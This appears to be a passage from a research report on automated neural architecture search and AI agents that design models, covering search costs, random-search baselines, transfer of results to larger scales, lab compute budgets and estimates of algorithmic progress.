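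Pham and colleagues searched both for whole networks and for cells, so their figures help to show how much computing time was saved by narrowing the space and how much by sharing weights. Narrowing the space to cells, without sharing weights, cut the time about 12-fold, from at least 16,800 GPU-days to at least 1,350, though some of that reduction came from faster chips and shorter training. Sharing weights while still searching for whole networks cut it more than 50,000-fold, to 0.32 GPU-days. Doing both took 0.45 GPU-days, so narrowing the space saved no time once weights were shared. It did improve the result, giving an error of 3.54% with 4.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 4.23% and 21.3 million for whole networks.

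The time for a single run understates how much computing time these searches took. Liu and colleagues had to repeat ENAS eight times to get a similar result, which took four GPU-days. Their own method took 6.5 GPU-days, including choosing the best of four runs and training the final network. That is still less than a thousandth of what Zoph and Le's search used.

### Random search as a baseline

A good result can come from the search method, the space it explores or the way researchers train the final network. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two controls to tell these causes apart. Random sampling takes one design from the space without testing it, and random search tests several and keeps the best.

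Liu and colleagues had compared DARTS, which had an error of 2.76%, with the best of 24 random designs, which had an error of 3.29%. Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They trained every design briefly, trained the best quarter four times as long, and repeated the process, which let them test over 700 designs in nine GPU-days. The winner's average error was 3.03%, while their own run of DARTS reached 2.78% in ten GPU-days. Random search with shared weights reached 2.85%. Gradient descent therefore helped, but much less than the earlier comparison suggested.

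*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling from the same search spaces on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the designs chosen by search were worse on average than designs picked at random. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from any search was 0.69 percentage points. Changes to the training recipe, such as cutout and longer training, moved accuracy by more than 3 points.

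They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. The success rate per trial, p, depends on how accurate a design must be to count as working. Every design passes a threshold of 96%, but none passes 98%, so p is probably below 1.4% at the higher threshold. With the best training recipe, however, one of eight random designs from the same space reached 98.15%. Engineers who kept the old recipe could have spent years searching for a better architecture when they needed a better training recipe.

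Some evidence does favor guided search over random choice. Pham and colleagues trained one random pair of cells from the ENAS search space, and its error was 6.77%, almost twice that of the pair ENAS found. A single random pair is weak evidence, though, and when Yang and colleagues averaged eight random designs from the same space, they found almost no difference from ENAS on CIFAR-10. The NASNet results are stronger evidence. After the same number of trials, the best design from reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point ahead of the best from random search, although this was on small networks with short training.

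### How well cheap tests pick winners

These searches test small or partly trained networks, so they depend on the results carrying over to full-size, fully trained ones. Of four designs from Li and Talwalkar's DARTS run, the one that led after 100 passes over the data came last after 600. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, full training took four GPU-hours per design, partial training took 19 minutes, and scoring with shared weights took 0.8 minutes, but the two faster methods were less reliable.

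Shared weights are especially poor at picking the single best design. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared the rankings they produce with the results of training every design separately. The design that shared weights ranked first typically came between 15th and 19th when trained separately. The shared-weight rankings still contained enough information to help discard bad designs.

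Yang and colleagues tested whether size changes the ranking of designs by training 32 designs with 8 cells and again with 20. The two rankings agreed on which of two designs was better about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers trained 32 designs twice at the same size, changing only the random starting numbers, the rankings agreed 74% of the time. Random variation between training runs could therefore explain the changes in ranking, which the researchers attributed to depth.

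These tests are unusually hard because the designs are so similar that small random differences can reverse their order. A short test can work well when designs differ more. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. The rank correlation between short and longer training was 0.90 among 20 random designs (1 would mean identical rankings) and 0.73 among 20 designs from a trained controller, which had already ruled out many poor ones. Short tests therefore seem better at rejecting bad designs than at choosing between good ones.

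### Searches over wider spaces

People limited the searches described so far to stacks of familiar image-processing layers. Google researchers later tried to let the program make more of the design decisions.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to improve the transformer for translation. The researchers included the transformer in the first population and gave longer training only to candidates that did well early on. The design they found matched the translation quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. This is a useful saving, but the researchers had supplied the main idea, the transformer.

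So and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, started from the transformer again but used evolutionary search to change the basic operations in the program that defines it. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of the function that each layer applies to its numbers, and adding a small convolution, which mixes information from neighbouring words, to the attention mechanism. A language model with 500 million adjustable numbers then needed a quarter of the training computation, and the advantage grew with scale.

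*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and used an evolutionary search to fill them with basic mathematical operations. The search discovered small neural networks that learned by backpropagation, although the researchers had built neither into it. Later runs also found refinements such as averaging the network's weights over the course of training.

This is the best evidence that a search can find a learning method without starting from one. But even for simple tasks, acceptable programs could be as rare as one in 10^12. At that rate, random search would need about 2.3 trillion trials to have a 90% chance of finding one. Evolution needed far fewer because it could build on programs that partly worked. People still supplied the operations, the tasks, the scoring and a skeleton that divided each program into setting up, predicting and learning. The tasks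 were also tiny, and the methods the search found had been known for decades. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the approach as prohibitively expensive.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training. They started from AdamW, a standard optimizer, tested candidates on small tasks and simplified the best program by hand. The result, Lion, needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per adjustable number instead of two. Lion cut the computation for training one image classifier by up to a factor of five. On language models, it did about as well as the Adam family, which includes AdamW, or slightly better.

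The searches that improved on current methods began with a strong human design, while AutoML-Zero began without one and rediscovered old methods. Jeong and colleagues cite several studies that found the choice of search space matters at least as much as the search algorithm. Language-model agents have started to write the search spaces too.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Tuning raises the same problem of scale, because the best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider. A setting that works in a small model can therefore work badly in a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Tensor Programs V* that a method called muP keeps the best settings nearly constant as width changes. It scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the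 same amount in narrow and wide networks.

With Adam, muP makes the learning rate for the inner layers inversely proportional to the width. If 0.01 is best at a width of 256, muP uses 0.000625 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. It also divides each attention score by d, where Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d.

In their largest test, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published version of GPT-3 at that size, and tuning used 7% as much computation as the final training. However, muP does not carry over every setting. For instance, those that stop a network from memorising its training data depend on the size of the model and the amount of data.

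Developers can also find the best settings at several small sizes and extend the trend to larger ones. The company DeepSeek did this for its models in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024). In its fitted formulas, the best learning rate is proportional to C^(−0.125), where C is the computation used for training, and the best batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model, is proportional to C^0.327. With a thousand times more computation, the best learning rate is 58% lower and the best batch size is almost ten times as large.

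Fitting such rules can itself take a lot of computation. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours, to find rules for these two settings. The predicted settings gave results within about 0.1% of the best found by exhaustive search. The experiment took almost twice as many GPU-days as Zoph and Le's search, on much faster chips, but other developers can now use the rules without repeating it.

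### Changes that failed to carry over

Changes to a model's design have a worse record than changes to its settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor or had been developed by other researchers in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer did not beat the ordinary transformer at predicting text.

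The test may have been too harsh, because Narang and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters separately for each change, and a new design often needs its own settings, according to Google's tuning guide. But a change that helps only with its inventors' code and settings is of limited use to anyone else. Many of these changes came from papers that reported an improvement, so a forecaster who counts published improvements as successful trials will overestimate p.

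Even with careful tuning, small-scale results do not reliably predict how much an optimizer will help larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers and compared them on language models of four sizes. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Primer's advantage, by contrast, had grown with scale, so a forecaster cannot apply a fixed correction to small-scale results.

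### What this means for the waiting time

The success rates in these experiments range from nearly every design in the DARTS space, if the bar for success is modest, to about one program in 10^12 in AutoML-Zero. Much of this difference comes from how many decisions people had made before the search began. Years of human research on image recognition helped make p high in the DARTS space, and the 6.5 GPU-days do not include that work. A forecaster therefore cannot take p from a search over familiar image networks and use it for a kind of system that nobody has designed.

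The success rate per trial, p, is even lower if some designs that look promising in small trials fail at full size. Suppose one small trial in 5,000 produces a promising design, and only one promising design in five works at full size. Then p is 1/25,000. Thirty independent groups that together run 3,000 trials a year would need about 19 years for a 90% chance of finding a working design, compared with 3.8 years if every promising design worked.

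Cheaper trials can more than make up for this. Partial training made trials on CIFAR-10 about 12 times cheaper. If the same saving applied here, the thirty groups could run 36,000 trials a year on the same budget and finish in 1.6 years. But they would also have to test about 11 promising designs at full size, which could take most of the money if one full-size run costs as much as thousands of small ones.

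This calculation assumes that the right design looks promising in a small trial. If all the designs that would work at full size fail that trial, p is zero for that search, even though the space contains a solution.

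## Experiments with AI agents that design architectures

In the newest searches, a language model proposes the designs, working as an agent that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. In each round, the agent reads the code of the current design and the record of earlier trials, proposes a change, explains why it should help, and rewrites the code. The search software then trains a small model with the new code, scores it and adds the result to the record. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search ran much the same cycle, but changed the designs at random.

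The search space is also different. The NASNet controller chose among 13 operations that people had listed, whereas an agent can use any operation it can write as code. People still limit the search by deciding which parts of the program the agent may edit and which tests a candidate must pass.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to let agents rewrite a program freely. It compared six agent systems that could do this with TPE, a standard tuning method that could only choose settings from a predefined list. The starting point was a short program that trains a language model with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers). There were nine separate goals, such as finding the smallest model, or the one using the least memory, that still predicts text acceptably. Each search had up to 100 trials, and each trial could train a model for up to ten minutes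 on one GPU.

With Claude Opus 5 as the language model, the agent systems' smallest models had 13 to 18 million parameters, and TPE's had 26 million. The agents cut peak memory from 44 gigabytes to between 0.4 and 1.6, and TPE cut it to 5.9. TPE's list came from a project with a different goal, lowering prediction error in a fixed time. TPE would probably have done better with lists written for these nine goals, but someone would have had to write them.

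### Seventeen tasks for $988

Jeong and colleagues divide the work between an agent and an ordinary evolutionary search. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first designs complete networks for a task, with a training recipe for each, in up to 160 trials. It then splits its best design into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. The evolutionary search tries combinations of these alternatives for up to 160 more trials. To save computation, they run each trial for only 30% of the proposed training length and at most an hour.

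The 17 test tasks ranged from classifying heart recordings to predicting the winner of a chess game from the position on the board. On 11 of them, the system beat all the baselines, which were published results from earlier automated searches and from designs by specialists. Each task cost between $11.64 and $101.78. The total was $988, with $220 spent on the language model and $768 on renting GPUs.

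The system trained roughly 4,500 designs at about 22 cents each. It beat the published record on 11 tasks, which works out to about 409 trials and $90 for each of those tasks.

Even for this kind of progress, $90 is a low estimate. It leaves out the repeated runs, the side experiments and the work of the people who built the system. The GPUs were older cards that rented for about eight cents an hour each. Some of the improvements were tiny, such as the drop in error from 0.28 to 0.27 on the heart recordings. Most of the 11 successes also depend on a single run each. On one of them, the Language task, the error averaged 2.10% over ten runs, slightly worse than the published 2.08%.

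The figure also doesn't measure the cost of finding a new kind of system, because people already knew how to build networks that could do these tasks. In the earlier example of thirty groups, a trial cost $100,000 and one in 5,000 worked, so a working design cost $500 million on average. The study provides no evidence about either the cost of a trial or the success rate in such a search.

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe, Jeong and colleagues kept the agent's first design for six tasks and let it improve only the recipe for 160 trials. On a task that uses tiled photographs, the error fell from 70% to 57%. When the agent could change the architecture too, the error fell to 11%. Changing both beat changing only the recipe on five of the six tasks. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found that the recipe mattered more than the choice of network in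 the DARTS space. This is probably because every network in that space already suited the task, while the agent's first attempt at an unfamiliar task often did not.

The agent improved its designs quickly and then stalled. Over ten repeats, the evolutionary search improved on the agent's design by a statistically significant amount in three of the six tasks. In the other three, its average result was slightly worse than the agent's.

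### Sixteen agents and a new memory layer

In ordinary attention, a model compares each word with every earlier word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so the work grows only in proportion to the length, but the memory can lose details. Researchers have proposed many rules for what to store in this memory and how to correct it, which makes linear attention a convenient problem for agents.

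*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) introduced ASI-Arch, an early system for designing architectures in which agents act as researcher, engineer and analyst. The paper reported that the number of discoveries grows with the amount of computation used.

The number of designs that beat a fixed baseline is weak evidence of a breakthrough. If the success rate per trial stays constant, doubling the trials doubles that number, even if the later designs are no better than the earlier ones. New records are much rarer. By Jones's 1/K rule for independent draws, going from 1,000 trials to 2,000 adds only 0.7 of a record on average.

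*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the number of rounds at 80 and tested how good a design a team could find. The team had 16 agents, all running the same language model, GPT-6 Astra. Each began with a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as computer memory caches or the statistics of noisy signals. In each round one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. A design also had to take at most 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline.

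Of the 80 proposals, 63 resulted in a trained and scored model. Each model had 150 million parameters and took about 1.56 × 10^19 FLOP to train, two-thirds of what the larger version of the original transformer took. The whole search used about 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 20% more than a single training run at the next size up, 1.3 billion parameters. That run took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token.

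The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design that stores what it has read in a matrix. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector that contributes the same background information regardless of what the model is looking up. When the memory makes a wrong prediction, the model first uses the error to update the vector, then uses the remaining error to update the matrix.

The winner's advantage was partly specific to the test that the search used. On retrieval (finding a fact planted in a long text), the winner scored 50% in the search's quick test and the baseline 29%, but in the full evaluation they scored 30% and 26%. The quick test gave the model the beginning of each answer and, at every step, the correct answer so far. On the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 word fragments, the winner scored 98% in the quick test but 1% when it had to write the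 answer itself, while the baseline scored 25% and 19%. A search with many trials is likely to find designs that exploit such a gap, and more trials would make this more likely.

The design nevertheless beat the baseline at the larger size on the average of every group of tests. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 1.9% lower than the baseline's on Wikipedia text, compared with 3.1% lower at the small size. Its lead on retrieval shrank from four percentage points to less than half a point, but on common-sense questions it went from slightly behind to almost two points ahead. This is an encouraging sign that gains at a small size carry over to a larger one, although it comes from one design and one training run. Liu and colleagues enlarged only the winner, so their experiment does not show how often a good small design remains good when enlarged.

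### Screening on small amounts of data

In *Discovered, Not Designed*, a study from Meta, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured that survival rate. They had GPT-5.5 improve the architecture and training of a language model with 185 million parameters. Full training used about 97 billion word fragments. They compared two ways of using the same total amount of computation.

In the direct method, five searches trained every candidate on the full data, which limited each search to 14 trials. In the method called Population Evolution, five searches of 100 trials each trained their candidates on 2% or 5% of the data. A promising change went on to full training only if it improved the model in at least two of the other four searches, and then on two separate subsets that each held about a tenth of the data.

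| Method | Trials in the searches | Full training runs | Runs that gained at least 1% | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Population Evolution | 500 | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |

Measured by training steps, the 500 small trials took about as much computation as 19 full runs. They produced one full-size success for every 38 proposals. At that rate, the direct method would still have had a 16% chance of finding nothing in 70 attempts. The table is therefore stronger evidence that small trials allow more attempts than it is that they lead to better ideas.

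Gains on smaller datasets often shrank in full training. All 39 changes that reached full training had improved accuracy by at least 2% on both of the larger subsets, but only a third improved it by at least 1% on the full data. The earlier calculation assumed that one promising design in five works at full size, which now looks somewhat pessimistic for changes of this kind. For models that handle images as well as text, 57 of 61 changes succeeded.

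The higher rate may be due more to the baseline than to the changes. Peng and colleagues tuned the starting model's settings on every subset but not at full size, where tuning would have taken too much computation. For the image models, the full-size baseline's learning rate was about a fifth of the values tuned on the largest subsets. Longer runs often need lower learning rates, but this one may have been too low, in which case some successful changes only made up for poor settings. The comparison between the two search methods is still fair because both used the same baseline.

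The gains were also modest. The model's average accuracy on seven tests rose from about 40.3% to 41.25%, a relative increase of 2.48%. The company discloses only that a complete run takes thousands of GPU-hours, which implies an average of roughly 80 to 800 GPU-hours for each of the 13 successes.

In a separate experiment, agents modified the algorithm that trains a coding model by trial and error. The best change raised the score by 6.64% on the problems that Peng and colleagues used to select it. On 632 new problems, the model trained with this change solved 23.10%, slightly fewer than the 23.26% with the original algorithm. When a search picks the best of many noisy scores, some of the apparent gain is luck, so counting successes on the selection test overstates p.

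### Many short trials or fewer long ones

A group with a fixed amount of computing has to decide how long each trial should run. Chen and colleagues gave four searches 20 GPU-hours each to find the smallest model with a prediction error of at most 2.0 bits per byte, a very loose limit.

| Training time per trial | Trials | Parameters in the smallest model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 | 123,272 | 1.99 |
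| 40 minutes | 30 | 3.2 million | 1.20 |
| 80 minutes | 15 | 11.5 million | 1.06 |
| 100 minutes | 12 | 7.9 million | 1.15 |

The search with the most trials won by a wide margin on the stated goal, but its model barely met the limit and predicts text far worse than the other three models. If the limit had been 1.1, only the winning model from the 80-minute search would have passed, although agents that knew of a stricter limit would have searched differently. Chen and colleagues warn that the experiment does not identify the best trial length, because the quality of the models changed along with the number of trials.

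Short trials can also select programs that fall behind when trained for longer. Chen and colleagues took six winning programs from the main searches, in which each candidate trained for ten minutes, and trained them again for an hour. The agents had optimised these programs to reach a quality target quickly, with little data or in few steps. After 30 minutes they were well ahead of the starting program. One had reached a quality that the starting program needed 48 minutes and 76% more data to match. But after 60 minutes all six were behind the starting program.

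The problem may have been the learning rate schedules rather than the architectures. In two of the programs, the agents had set the learning rate to fall to zero or nearly zero, and it got there within 24 to 27 minutes, so the models almost stopped learning. A person who enlarged these designs would retune the schedule first. An automatic search that judges candidates after ten minutes doesn't measure how they perform after an hour, so it will keep choosing settings that fail later.

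Ideas from the short trials held up better in longer training than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries in a library and started a new search in which each candidate trained for up to an hour. The agents could use, change or ignore anything in the library. Their final design had the same number of parameters as the starting program and reduced the error from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte. With equal computation, its training error was 2.8% lower. Short trials can therefore supply ideas for longer ones, but the longer trials are still necessary, and a forecast should include the time they take.

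### How the agents' organisation affects the result

Elaborate teams of agents did not reliably beat a simpler system that improves a single program step by step. Chen and colleagues built such a system, which tries one change at a time and keeps the change if it helps. It ranked second of seven systems with Claude Opus 5 and second of six with GPT-6 Astra. The best system with Opus 5 was AutoScientists, a team of cooperating agents. With GPT-6 Astra, AutoScientists came fifth, partly because it ran only 30 of its 100 trials on average.

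A variant of the simple system keeps up to four programs and tries two changes to each before choosing which to keep. It did worse than the simple system with both language models. With 100 trials, it could run only about a dozen rounds, while the simple system could learn from nearly 100 results in turn. Running trials in parallel saves calendar time, but when the number of trials is fixed, it leaves fewer chances to learn from one trial before designing the next, so each trial contributes less.

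The number of trials needed also varied a lot. Four of the systems with Opus 5 reached exactly the same result on one goal, cutting the training time from 600 seconds to 270. They first reached it after 12, 39, 50 and 99 trials.

Liu and colleagues let up to eight agents work at once, but only one could write a proposal at a time, so that no two would propose the same thing. They then repeated the search with parts of the organisation removed. In one version, the agents had no scientific profiles. In another, they lost their private notes after each round but could still read the shared record. In a third, they took equal turns, whereas in the full team, agents got more turns if their designs had recently done well or if they had tried little.

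| Team | Designs scored | Designs that beat the one they built on | Best score (baseline = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 63 | 9 of 41 | 1.04 |
| Equal turns | 68 | 15 of 46 | 0.76 |
| No private memory | 65 | 5 of 32 | 0.56 |
| No scientific profiles | 67 | 12 of 42 | 0.54 |

The full team found the best design, but its success rate was only 22%, compared with 33% for the team with equal turns and 29% for the team without profiles, which finished last. Weak designs are easier to improve than strong ones, so a forecaster who measures p as the share of changes that help could rank the full team last of the three.

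The team without profiles found its best design in round 22 and did not improve on it in the remaining 58 rounds, while the full team was still improving in round 68. This fits the idea that identical agents share blind spots and that different backgrounds reduce them. But the table has only one search per team, and the best result of about 65 trials varies considerably by chance. If the organisation made no difference, the full team would still rank first among the four about a quarter of the time.

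Sharing results between searches helped Meta's agents on average, but not evenly across datasets. Peng and colleagues ran searches on five datasets to improve a system that recommends videos and live streams. With shared results, the average best gain rose from 7.0% to 9.0%. One dataset accounts for the whole difference. On the other four, the isolated searches did better, averaging 6.5% against 5.4% with sharing. If designs that one search invented and another copied are also counted, the average with sharing rises to 11.3%, and sharing still does better when any one dataset is left out.

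None of these experiments measures the duplication penalty for thirty research groups. Measuring it would require running the same search with different numbers of agents and comparing how long the search took each time to reach the same result.

### New concepts or new combinations

The waiting time depends heavily on whether agents can supply ideas as well as test them. If they only recombine known parts, they shorten T(search), but T(idea) still depends on people. If they can think of the right sort of design themselves, they could shorten both.

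Most of what AI agents have found so far closely resembles published work. Meta's 13 successful changes adjust the existing optimizer Muon, alter the settings of a standard method for encoding word order, or average the model's weights from late in training. Weight averaging produced the largest gain. It had been tried in one search, and the agent in a second search, which could read that result, later refined the technique by restricting the averaging to about the final fifth of training.

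Chen and colleagues list 32 findings from their searches and compare nine of them with earlier work. All nine have a recognisable predecessor. In one, the agents replaced eight separate layers with one layer used eight times and let the model learn how much weight to give each use. Looped transformers already existed, and another group had recently studied how to scale their repeated steps, though with a different rule. In another, a single table of word vectors serves three purposes, whereas a 2016 method used one table for two. The language models' training data probably included descriptions of many of these earlier methods.

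Different language models can also recall the same answer. On a fluid-flow task, three versions of Claude each proposed the Fourier neural operator, a published architecture for the kind of equations that describe such flow. When Jeong and colleagues had one of these models write alternatives for the main layers, every alternative kept the same basic operation, so the evolutionary search had no useful variation to select from.

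The history of Context-First DeltaNet is the other side's best example. One agent added the vector to the matrix memory, building on a published idea. A second changed what the vector represents. A third, with a profile in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. In the next version, the matrix learned before the vector, which improved word prediction but damaged retrieval and common-sense reasoning. A fourth agent used this failure as evidence about which memory should learn first, reversed the order and produced the winning design. Nobody had listed the order of learning as an option, so one agent had to identify the choice before another could explain why one order had failed.

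Human inventions often look similar up close. If a new arrangement of known parts cannot count as a concept, the transformer hardly counts either.

The agents' work arguably also counts as conceptual by a practical standard, which is whether it turns a hopeless search space into one where p is tolerable. Jeong and colleagues ran random search inside the spaces that their agent had written. On the task with tiled photographs, 160 random trials reached an error of 11%. In a very general space that people had designed, 1,000 random trials reached an error of only 69%, when guessing among the four classes would give 75%. The agent had made good designs common enough to find by chance. But it did so by choosing suitable parts from those it knew, and a specialist in image recognition could probably have done the same.

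On balance, the evidence suggests that the agents mostly recombine existing ideas, with some real reasoning about why designs fail. They have not yet shown that they can make an advance as large as the transformer, but these experiments gave them little opportunity to do so. Liu and colleagues' agents could change the memory layer but not the rest of each layer or the network's depth and width. Meta's agents could rewrite more of the model, but not how it divides text into pieces, the amount of training or the tests. Jeong and colleagues' agent designed its own starting networks, while the other searches started from strong human designs. All the searches rewarded immediate gains on familiar measures, so a new learning principle whose first crude version did worse than the baseline would have been scored as a failure.

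The searches were also short. If one proposal in 5,000 contained an important new principle, a search that scored 63 designs would have a 1.3% chance of including one, and a search with 500 trials would have a 9.5% chance. The searches in *Auto-Research Arena* ran about 9,500 trials in total, enough to expect almost two such proposals at that rate. But those trials lasted ten minutes at most, and the winning programs fell behind within an hour.

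## What laboratory records and measured progress show

The agents in these experiments logged every trial, but their searches were small. The companies that build the leading models spend billions of dollars on trials and publish few of the results. Outsiders have to estimate how much these companies search from press reports about budgets, stock market filings and what a few unusually open developers disclose.

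### How laboratories divide their computing

In September 2024 OpenAI showed investors its expected computing costs for that year. According to press reports, these included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which makes research spending for 2024 $2 billion and total research and development spending $5 billion.

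It then estimated how much of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The most expensive run was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thought used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, while the low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare this estimate with those for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

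| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese budgets come from the companies, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu divided each model's training FLOP by a chip's speed, assumed that most training reaches 15% to 35% of that speed, and multiplied by an assumed hourly price. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

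Only part of the rest of the money went to trials. It also paid for synthetic training data and for models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

The OpenAI figure is also two years old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Part of the research budget that once paid for experiments may now pay for AI labour.

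*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for one series of models at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo language models. These runs used 680,000 of the series' 1.65 million GPU-hours (41%). The average run took 836 GPU-hours, which costs about $1,700 at $2 an hour. A trial in the example of thirty groups costs sixty times as much.

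Development took a much larger share of the computing for the next series, Olmo 3. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 6.85 million GPU-hours for development, or 82% of the total, and 1.49 million for the final runs. They attribute the increase to the number of training stages. Each stage has its own data and settings, so it needs its own search. Development took 68.5% of the computing in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It took more than 91% in every stage of post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason.

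*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on 1,024 H100s. That excludes any research that might have changed the recipe. All the development work for the series would take 279 days on the same cluster. So for a developer with one cluster, T(search) is several times as long as T(run), even when the design is familiar and most of the work is tuning it and choosing data.

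### How fast the methods improve

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown made an influential early measurement of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. According to Cotra's summary, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they rebuilt six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet's performance. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On the fitted trend, the computation needed halves about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra started from this rate and lowered it further for her forecast, which is the main reason the date she predicted was too late.

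Language models seem to have improved faster, but nobody outside the companies can rebuild the leading ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two substitutes for rebuilding them. Researchers can find models that reached the same level of performance at different dates and plot how much computation each one took, or they can fit an equation that relates performance to computation and date across many models. The central estimates for pre-training mostly lie between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. The author's guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

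Such estimates can be badly wrong. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the computation, which would imply a 244-million-fold improvement over a year. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and a small model that learned from a larger one looks more efficient than it is because the estimate leaves out the larger model's training. The models with the best methods also tend to use the most computation, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. One correction for this reduces an earlier estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten.

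A controlled experiment avoids these problems but has to be small. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took one open model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Better recipes cut the computation needed for a given test score 3.7-fold over the period, and better text cut it 12-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold reduction if the two gains had multiplied (3.7 × 12).

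This experiment probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully filtered text, while a large one can absorb worse text without much harm. The write-up also argues that many new designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure. Even so, a forecaster who takes 3-fold or 10-fold a year as the pace of new architectures is probably counting a lot of work on data. That work suits repeated trials, since a researcher can filter the text in a new way, train a model on it and see whether the score rises.

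### A few large ideas and many small ones

A statistical study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In a small transformer, they varied the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the encoding of word order and other standard parts.

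Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the saving from replacing the LSTM (the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017) with the transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold. When the researchers made all the changes together, they measured only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for three things they did not test, including better data, raise the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000.

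The missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and measured how far their prediction error remained above its lowest possible value. With C FLOP of training, this remaining error was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. To match an LSTM trained with C FLOP, a transformer therefore needs FLOP proportional to C^(0.067/0.093) = C^0.72. The transformer's advantage is the LSTM's computation divided by its own, which grows as C^0.28 and so almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one.

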